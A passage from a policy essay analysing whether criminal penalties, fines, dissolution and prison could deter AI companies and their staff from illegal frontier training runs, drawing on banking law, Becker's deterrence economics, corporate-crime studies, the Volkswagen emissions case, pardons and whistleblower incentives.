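Britain tried a more direct approach after the banking crisis of 2008. Section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 allows up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail. The prosecution must prove that the manager:

- took part in the decision, or failed to take available steps to prevent it;
- was aware at the time that it might cause the failure;
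- behaved in a way that fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position; and
- that the decision did cause the failure.

The offence took effect in March 2016 and does not cover earlier decisions, so it could not apply to the bankers whose conduct had prompted it. There is no known prosecution under it, which is unsurprising because few British banks have failed since 2016. The Bank of England sold the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank for £1 in March 2023 because its American parent had collapsed.

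The requirements would make prosecution difficult even after a large failure. Banks usually fail after many decisions and a change in the market, so prosecutors would have to show that a particular decision was a cause. The manager must also have been aware of the risk, which protects a chief executive who received only summaries that played it down.

An equivalent offence would not cover the coding company's engineer or investor, because neither is a senior manager. The head of research would meet the tests of awareness and very poor conduct at the restart. But if the offence also required a disaster, nobody could be prosecuted until the model had caused one. Hernández's objection to outcome-based bans applies fully here. A legislature could drop the disaster requirement and punish a senior manager who restarts a run while aware of a serious risk, if doing so falls far below the standard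 expected of the job. That offence would define recklessness more narrowly than S. 5493 does, and a maximum of seven years would suit it better than 20.

The rules around the banking offence have been more useful than the offence itself. Each senior manager must have a written statement of the areas they are responsible for, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in those areas. The original version would have made managers prove they had taken such steps, as clause 22 of ControlAI's draft would, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to regulators before the rule took effect. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018, which locked many customers out of their accounts.

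If the coding company had been required to keep such a statement, it would have named one person responsible for reading the test report and deciding whether to restart. The regulator could have penalised that person for failing to take reasonable steps, without proving what the chief executive understood from two lines.

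## Whether the penalties would deter a well-funded firm

A ban that names the right defendants still fails if the penalties do not change their decisions. A fine on a leading AI company falls far short of economists' simple test for deterrence. Prison for the person making the decision does better in theory, if that person believes a conviction is reasonably likely.

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker treated crime as an ordinary choice. According to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, people offend if they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money lawfully. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the law deters if

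p × f > g

where *p* is the probability of punishment, *f* is its size in money and *g* is the gain from the offence. If a factory saves $2 million by dumping waste and has a 20% chance of conviction, the fine must be more than $10 million.

The same formula applies to prison once a prison term is expressed in money. Becker counted the earnings a prisoner loses and the value the prisoner places on freedom, so the same term costs more to someone who could earn more outside.

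A government can make up for catching fewer offenders by raising fines, but only up to the amount a company can pay. A 1% chance of a $200 million fine has the same average cost as a 20% chance of a $10 million fine and needs far fewer inspectors, but this works only if the company has $200 million. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) calls this the "deterrence trap". In its example, a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8% chance of conviction. The fine would have to be $12.5 million to offset the gain on average, but it would deter the company no more than a $10 million fine, because the company can't pay the rest.

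Heavy fines also hurt shareholders and staff who did nothing wrong, which makes courts reluctant to impose them. In 1981, Coffee doubted that many companies could pay a $100 million fine. The largest companies can now pay hundreds of times that, but the possible gains from breaking the law have grown too.

### A fine, dissolution and prison

In February 2026 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion and put its annualised revenue at $14 billion. The maximum fine in the British draft, 10% of turnover, would be $1.4 billion for a company of that size, or less than 0.4% of its value. The dollar figures will date quickly, but the percentage depends mainly on the ratio of revenue to valuation. Even if conviction were certain, the fine would deter only an offence that raised the company's value by less than the amount of the fine.

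The result changes if punishment also takes away the gain. Under the British draft, a court must order the destruction of the forbidden model, and a company that is dissolved also loses everything it had before. The table shows how likely punishment must be for a company that cares only about its expected value to obey the law.

| Rise in value if the offence succeeds | Fine only | Fine and loss of the gain | Dissolution |
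|---|---|---|---|
| 10% ($38 billion) | Never enough | 96% | 9% |
| Doubling ($380 billion) | Never enough | 99.6% | 50% |
| Tenfold ($3.4 trillion) | Never enough | Over 99.9% | 90% |

These rises depend on the project working. If the company saw only a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold rise, the figure for dissolution would fall from 90% to 47%. A start-up with a clever idea and little money has much less to lose, so the threat of dissolution would hardly affect it.

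Suppose the chief executive owns 2% of the company, worth $7.6 billion. Another $7.6 billion would change that person's life much less than the first did. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, if the executive would give up 90% of the fortune to avoid ten years in prison, a 23% chance of prison would outweigh a doubling of wealth, and a 50% chance would outweigh a tenfold rise. For the company, the chance of dissolution would have to be 50% to outweigh a doubling and 90% to outweigh a tenfold rise. How much the executive would give up is a guess, but getting richer makes extra billions matter less without making ten years of freedom matter less.

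### When employees need punishing too

A company that must pay for the harm it causes should want careful staff. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, explained why that may not be enough to make employees careful. In their example, a careless employee has a 4% chance of causing $500,000 of harm, and a careful one has a 1% chance. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 and reduces expected harm by $15,000. After an accident, the company can at most withhold a wage of about $32,000. Carelessness raises the chance of losing that wage by three percentage points, which costs the employee less than $1,000 on average, so the employee doesn't take care.

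If the state can also fine the employee $100,000, carelessness costs the employee about $4,000, so the employee takes care. The company also benefits, because it saves more on accidents than it pays in higher wages to cover the risk of the fine. If the employee has too little money for a fine to work, prison may do society more good than harm. Polinsky and Shavell would hold the company strictly liable but punish employees only for negligence, since a clear standard of care gives employees a stronger reason to meet it.

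Their argument applies more easily to an AI engineer who skips a safety test the company wanted done than to a forbidden training run the company itself wants. No developer could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so the company does not bear the full cost of the risk and may offer higher wages to get its employees' cooperation. An engineer who would want $20 million to accept a prison term, and who thinks the chance of one is 5%, would need about $1 million extra. For 50 engineers that comes to $50 million, which a company with $14 billion in revenue could afford without much trouble. At a 50% chance of prison, the total would be $500 million, and many engineers would refuse at any price.

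Coffee wanted prosecutors to pursue both the company and the individuals. The same evidence can often be used against both, and each defendant has a reason to testify against the others in return for a lighter sentence.

### Certainty and severity

In Becker's formula, a 10% increase in the probability of punishment deters someone indifferent to risk as much as a 10% increase in its size. Real offenders seem to respond much more to the probability. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence* that the certainty of getting caught matters most. He relied heavily on five studies of the threat of prison.

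| Setting | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid court fines | Randomly assigned ways of making people pay, some with an imminent threat of jail | The threat of even a short stay made many pay |
| California's "three strikes" law | People with two serious convictions, and people tried for a second but convicted of something lesser | About 20% fewer arrests among those facing the long third sentence |
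| Gun crime in Richmond, Virginia | Adults facing longer federal sentences, juveniles, and other cities | No apparent effect |
| Florida teenagers | Offending just before and after 18, when adult courts take over | A tiny drop, possibly due to chance |
| Young men across the United States | Expected risk of jail and self-reported crime on reaching adulthood | Expected risk rose 5.2 percentage points, with no convincing change in crime |

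Nagin inferred that lengthening an already long sentence deters very little, while a short sentence that offenders expect to receive can deter a good deal. On that view, most of the deterrent effect of prison terms in an AI ban would come from the first few years, and a life sentence would deter hardly more than a 20-year one.

A company with a legal department is more likely than a teenager or a debtor to know the maximum sentence and take it seriously, which is a reason to expect severity to matter somewhat more. But executives also have more to lose before any sentence, since they can lose their jobs and reputations when they are arrested. Nagin thinks losses of that kind may help explain why certainty matters so much.

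### What studies of corporate crime found

The evidence on companies is weaker. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found 265 eligible studies for *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. They had enough data to calculate 25 average effects for different policies and types of study. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four of those were statistically significant, and none was strong.

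Punishing companies had an average correlation of 0.083 with deterrence across ten results, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.18, which is compatible with no effect. Even if the estimate is right, punishment would account for less than 1% of the variation in offending. The average for punishing individuals was smaller, at 0.029 across 11 results. Combining several approaches did slightly better, with statistically significant correlations of 0.114 for companies and 0.096 for individuals.

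Some of the apparent deterrence may come from weak research methods, because Simpson and colleagues found stronger effects in studies without experiments or statistical controls. In *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), the same team reanalysed 80 results from 58 studies and found that regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single approach that significantly deterred companies, though that result was inconsistent.

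The studies leave open whether prison deters executives, because they cover everything from fraud to missing paperwork and most of the punishments were mild and unlikely to be imposed. Nobody has tested a 20-year sentence for a corporate crime that inspectors were looking for. But a legislature cannot cite this research as evidence that its penalties will work. The better results for inspections and mixed approaches fit Nagin's conclusion about certainty.

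Companies also hide many of their crimes. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds normally become public. They studied the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to hire new auditors who had strong reason to scrutinize the old accounts, and compared the frauds that came to light at those companies with those that came to light elsewhere.

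### How often executives face charges

Prosecutors often settle with large companies through deferred prosecution agreements, as they did over Davis-Besse, or through non-prosecution agreements, under which they file no charges. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Brandon Garrett describes his study of 306 of these agreements from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in only 34% of the cases. They charged just over 400 people, who were mostly middle managers and included 26 chief executives.

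Of the 308 people convicted, 42% received jail or prison time, averaging 40 months. About 15% of the prosecutions failed, far more than usual in federal white-collar cases.

These figures give a rough estimate of *p* for a chief executive whose company has already settled. At most 26 of the 306 companies, or 8.5%, had a chief executive charged. If chief executives were convicted and jailed at the average rate for everyone charged, fewer than 3% went to prison. Many of the others had presumably done nothing criminal, so the risk for a guilty one is higher. Still, 3% is far below the 23% in the earlier example, and the estimate leaves out companies that were never caught.

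Garrett thinks prosecutors should keep pursuing companies as well as individuals, because only the company can pay adequate compensation and change how it works. He would allow these agreements only if the company helps identify the people responsible.

### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

Federal prosecutors filed 4,332 white-collar cases in fiscal year 2024, less than half the number 30 years earlier. TRAC's *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025), which uses government case records, projected only 3,862 for 2025. The Justice Department also dropped 23,000 criminal investigations, including white-collar cases, in the first six months of President Trump's second term as it moved staff to immigration (Morales and Armstrong, *Trump’s Justice Department Dropped 23,000 Criminal Investigations in Shift to Immigration*, 2026).

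Counts of corporate cases are less clear-cut. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* lists 74 guilty pleas, settlements and public decisions not to prosecute in 2025, down from 104 in 2024 but close to the 83 in 2023. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, counted 21 corporate guilty pleas in 2025. Common Dreams, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported 12 in 2026 by July. Boeing had been due to plead guilty to misleading air-safety regulators, but prosecutors dropped the charge and the company paid $243 million. *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, lists 205 companies whose inherited enforcement actions the administration had cancelled by October.

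Federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal year 2025, up from 80 the year before, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Organizations Section*. Much of that rise probably reflects decisions made in earlier years, because sentences often come years after an investigation begins. About two-thirds of the organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and only a fifth had 1,000 or more, according to the Commission's *Sentenced Organization Size*. The Justice Department's Fraud Section charged 265 individuals in 2025, 31 more than in 2024, according to JD Supra's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section’s 2025 Year in Review*.

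A large AI company looking at these numbers would not conclude that prosecution was likely. But it would have to allow for changes of government, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges. A company that breaks the law under a lenient administration may be prosecuted under a strict one.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen is an example of a very rich company that prosecutors did pursue. From 2009 it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen admitted the cheating to regulators in 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

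In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, just over 1% of a year's revenue. The recommended fine under the federal sentencing guidelines was at least $17 billion. Buying back cars, compensating owners and paying other penalties eventually brought the cost to more than €30 billion, or about 14% of a year's revenue. Volkswagen made a loss in 2015 but was profitable again in 2016. A company that size can evidently survive a bill larger than the basic maximum fine in the British draft.

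| Person | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer in California | 40 months in an American prison, 2017 |
| Oliver Schmidt | Head of an environmental and engineering office in Michigan | Seven years in an American prison and a $400,000 fine, 2017 |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary | Suspended sentence of 21 months and a €1.1 million payment, Germany, 2023 |
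| Four former managers and engineers | Development and engineering, Germany | Two prison sentences, the longer of four and a half years, and two suspended sentences, Germany, 2025 |
| Martin Winterkorn | Chief executive of Volkswagen | Charged in the United States in 2018 and never tried there; health problems halted his German trial |

Winterkorn denies wrongdoing. He lives in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. Schmidt was also in Germany when the scandal broke, but the FBI arrested him at Miami airport on his way home from a holiday in Florida.

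More senior people at Volkswagen tended to receive lighter sentences. The most senior of the four people convicted in 2025, a former board member of the Volkswagen brand, received a suspended sentence of 15 months. The outcome would give staff at German carmakers more reason to worry about travelling to America than about holding a senior job.

The Volkswagen emissions case is better evidence about how the chance of being caught affects deterrence than about how the severity of the penalty does. Engineers began work on the software in 2006, nine years before the company admitted to it, and for most of that time nobody outside the company was testing the cars on the road. A few researchers with portable equipment did more to end the cheating than the threat of prison had. The equivalent for AI would be independent measurement of what data centres are running.

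### Would a government really close the company?

Dissolution looked like a powerful deterrent in the table, but it would deter only executives who believe a government would use it. Arthur Andersen's collapse made that harder to believe. Thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs, and prosecutors made much more use of settlements in the years that followed. In 2013 the Attorney General, Eric Holder, told senators that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute. The next year he announced that "There is no such thing as too big to jail", as Garrett recalls.

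Andersen was an unusual case because its business depended on its reputation for honesty, and a convicted firm could not go on auditing listed companies. Gabriel Markoff, in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), looked at publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. This suggests that a conviction alone would not close a large AI developer, whose customers would care whether the models still worked and whether they could still lawfully buy them. Convictions could still be harmful, however, since prosecutors may have offered settlements to the companies most likely to collapse.

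A government would therefore have to close the company on purpose, against objections from its customers, its investors and perhaps the armed forces. The threat of closure would be more believable if the law let a court first transfer lawful services to another company, so that hospitals kept their software while the owners lost their shares.

Dissolution also leaves some of the people who made the decision unpunished. The shareholders lose their money, but a research director with rare skills could join a competitor within a week unless the penalties also included a ban on working in the industry.

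The threat of dissolution may even make a company less careful. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on a professional firm can discourage it from monitoring its own staff. If a single proven violation would end the firm, a partner who finds one has a strong reason to keep quiet. An AI company might likewise keep quiet about a bad test result. A law could reduce the problem by ruling out dissolution for companies that promptly report a violation and stop it.

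### A prize larger than any penalty

The tenfold rise in the table may be too small. Some developers expect superintelligence to transform the whole economy, and no fine or loss of shares could outweigh a gain that large.

A ban reduces what a company could gain from a forbidden system, because the company could not openly sell it, list it in its accounts or use it to attract ordinary investors. The company could still secretly use the system to improve lawful products, which might be very profitable, though a sudden run of discoveries would attract attention.

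A developer may break the law not only for money but also because it fears that a less careful competitor will develop the banned AI first. Reliable inspections of the competitor might remove that fear, whereas longer prison sentences would not. Deterrence in this industry depends partly on such reassurance, because each company has less reason to cheat if it can see that the others have stopped.

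### Expecting success to prevent punishment

Becker's formula treats the probability of punishment as separate from the success of the crime. That is reasonable for burglary, but an AI developer might believe that building superintelligence would make the firm too powerful to prosecute, or so useful that the government would forgive it. The developer would then expect to be punished only if the project failed or inspectors found it early, and a longer sentence would not make success less attractive.

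Penalties deter executives less if they believe that a very capable AI system would put them beyond the reach of the law, and a mistaken belief weakens deterrence as much as a correct one. The belief may well be wrong, because a company with such a system would still depend on electricity, chips and banks, all of which a government can cut off. And if the system really were beyond anyone's control, the executives would not be able to benefit from escaping punishment.

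The best response is to make discovery likely before the project succeeds. The training run in the earlier example lasts 87 days. If inspectors had a 2% chance of finding it each day, they would have an 83% chance of finding it before it finished. At 0.5% a day, the chance would be 35%. Raising the daily chance from 0.5% to 2% would deter a firm far more than raising the maximum sentence from 20 years to life.

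### Moving abroad

A company could also move its forbidden work to a country without a ban. Congress can make it a crime for Americans to do the work anywhere, as it has for nuclear weapons, but a defendant must be brought to court to be tried. Extradition treaties usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so a country that allowed the research would normally have no duty to extradite anyone for it.

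Moving an AI developer abroad is harder than moving a bank account. The company would need tens of thousands of restricted chips, a large power supply and researchers willing to emigrate, perhaps permanently. Schmidt's arrest suggests that anyone who left could be arrested on a visit home. These obstacles would probably stop many companies, but not one that a foreign government had invited and was prepared to supply. Preventing such a move would require an agreement between governments.

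### Legal costs and insurance

Most large American companies promise to pay their executives' legal costs. Delaware law lets a company pay for an executive's defence while a case is under way. The company may also reimburse a criminal fine if the executive acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. Companies also buy insurance for their directors and officers. These policies generally exclude deliberate crimes, but the exclusion often applies only after a final judgment, so the insurer may pay for years of litigation first.

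Insurers covered most of Volkswagen's 2021 settlement with its former executives over the emissions scandal. They agreed to pay the company about €270 million, while Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, agreed to pay €11.2 million.

Nobody can insure against a prison sentence. For fines, Congress could copy the foreign bribery statute, which forbids a company to pay a fine imposed on one of its employees. It should be more careful about restricting payment of defence costs. In *United States v. Stein* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 former partners and employees of the accounting firm KPMG because prosecutors had pressed the firm to stop paying the defendants' legal fees. Well-paid lawyers lower the probability of conviction, but they also protect innocent engineers who could not afford a long trial themselves.

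### Presidential pardons

The president can pardon anyone for a federal crime, even before charges are filed, but only after the crime has been committed. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric lorry company Nikola, whom a judge had sentenced to four years for fraud. In October he pardoned Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, who had already served four months. He also pardoned a company, the owner of the exchange BitMEX, which a court had fined $100 million.

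An executive with good political connections can also factor in the chance of a pardon. If the chance of conviction is 30% and the chance of a pardon afterwards is one in three, the chance of serving the sentence falls to 20%. In the earlier example, that drop is enough to stop the sentence from deterring. The leader of a company that had just built the most powerful technology in the world might reasonably put the chance of a pardon much higher.

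Congress cannot take away the president's power to pardon. But a presidential pardon does not cover state crimes, so a state could pass its own ban unless federal law prevented it. Even if the president pardoned the executives, a regulator could still shut down the data centre if the law let it do so without a conviction.

### Staff who refuse

The argument for criminal penalties is strongest when it concerns deterring a firm's staff. A founder may be willing to risk prison for a place in history. But the founder needs engineers, data-centre managers and finance staff, who are mostly ordinary employees with families and can find well-paid lawful work elsewhere. A modest chance of prison could make many of them refuse to take part, and the project might fail without them.

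Those who stay are also possible witnesses. If 50 people know about a forbidden run and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 78%. Rewards could raise that chance. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. The same share of a $1.4 billion fine would be $140 million to $420 million. A fine too small to deter the company could still be very useful as a reward for the person who reports it.

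Deterrence that relies on employees as potential witnesses works less well if a company selects staff who share the founder's beliefs, or tells each team too little to recognise the crime. It will also weaken as AI systems take over more of the work, because each run will need fewer people and so have fewer potential witnesses.

### Secrecy and reluctant juries

Harsh penalties may push the remaining developers into hiding. A secret project is likely to be smaller and slower, since it has to avoid the largest data centres and cannot recruit openly. It is also likely to be more dangerous for its size, because it cannot ask outsiders to test its models or warn anyone when something goes wrong. Whether harsh penalties are worthwhile despite this risk depends on how much computing power a dangerous system needs. Secret projects would matter little if only a few very large sites could train such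 a system, but they would be a serious danger if a warehouse of ordinary chips were enough.

Harsher penalties can also make punishment less likely. Becker noted that juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is very high, and that eighteenth-century England seldom carried out the death sentences it prescribed for lesser crimes. Suppose a jury would convict an engineer 40% of the time if the sentence were five years, but only 10% of the time if it were 20. The average punishment is two years in both cases, and if Nagin is right about certainty, the shorter sentence deters more. Prosecutors may also hesitate to seek a very long sentence and accept a plea to a lesser offence instead.

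If the same very high maximum sentence applies to possessing a forbidden system and to training it further, a company that already has one has little to lose by continuing to train it. The economist George Stigler made this point about theft in 1970, writing that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. A much lower penalty for possession than for continued training would give the company a reason to stop training.
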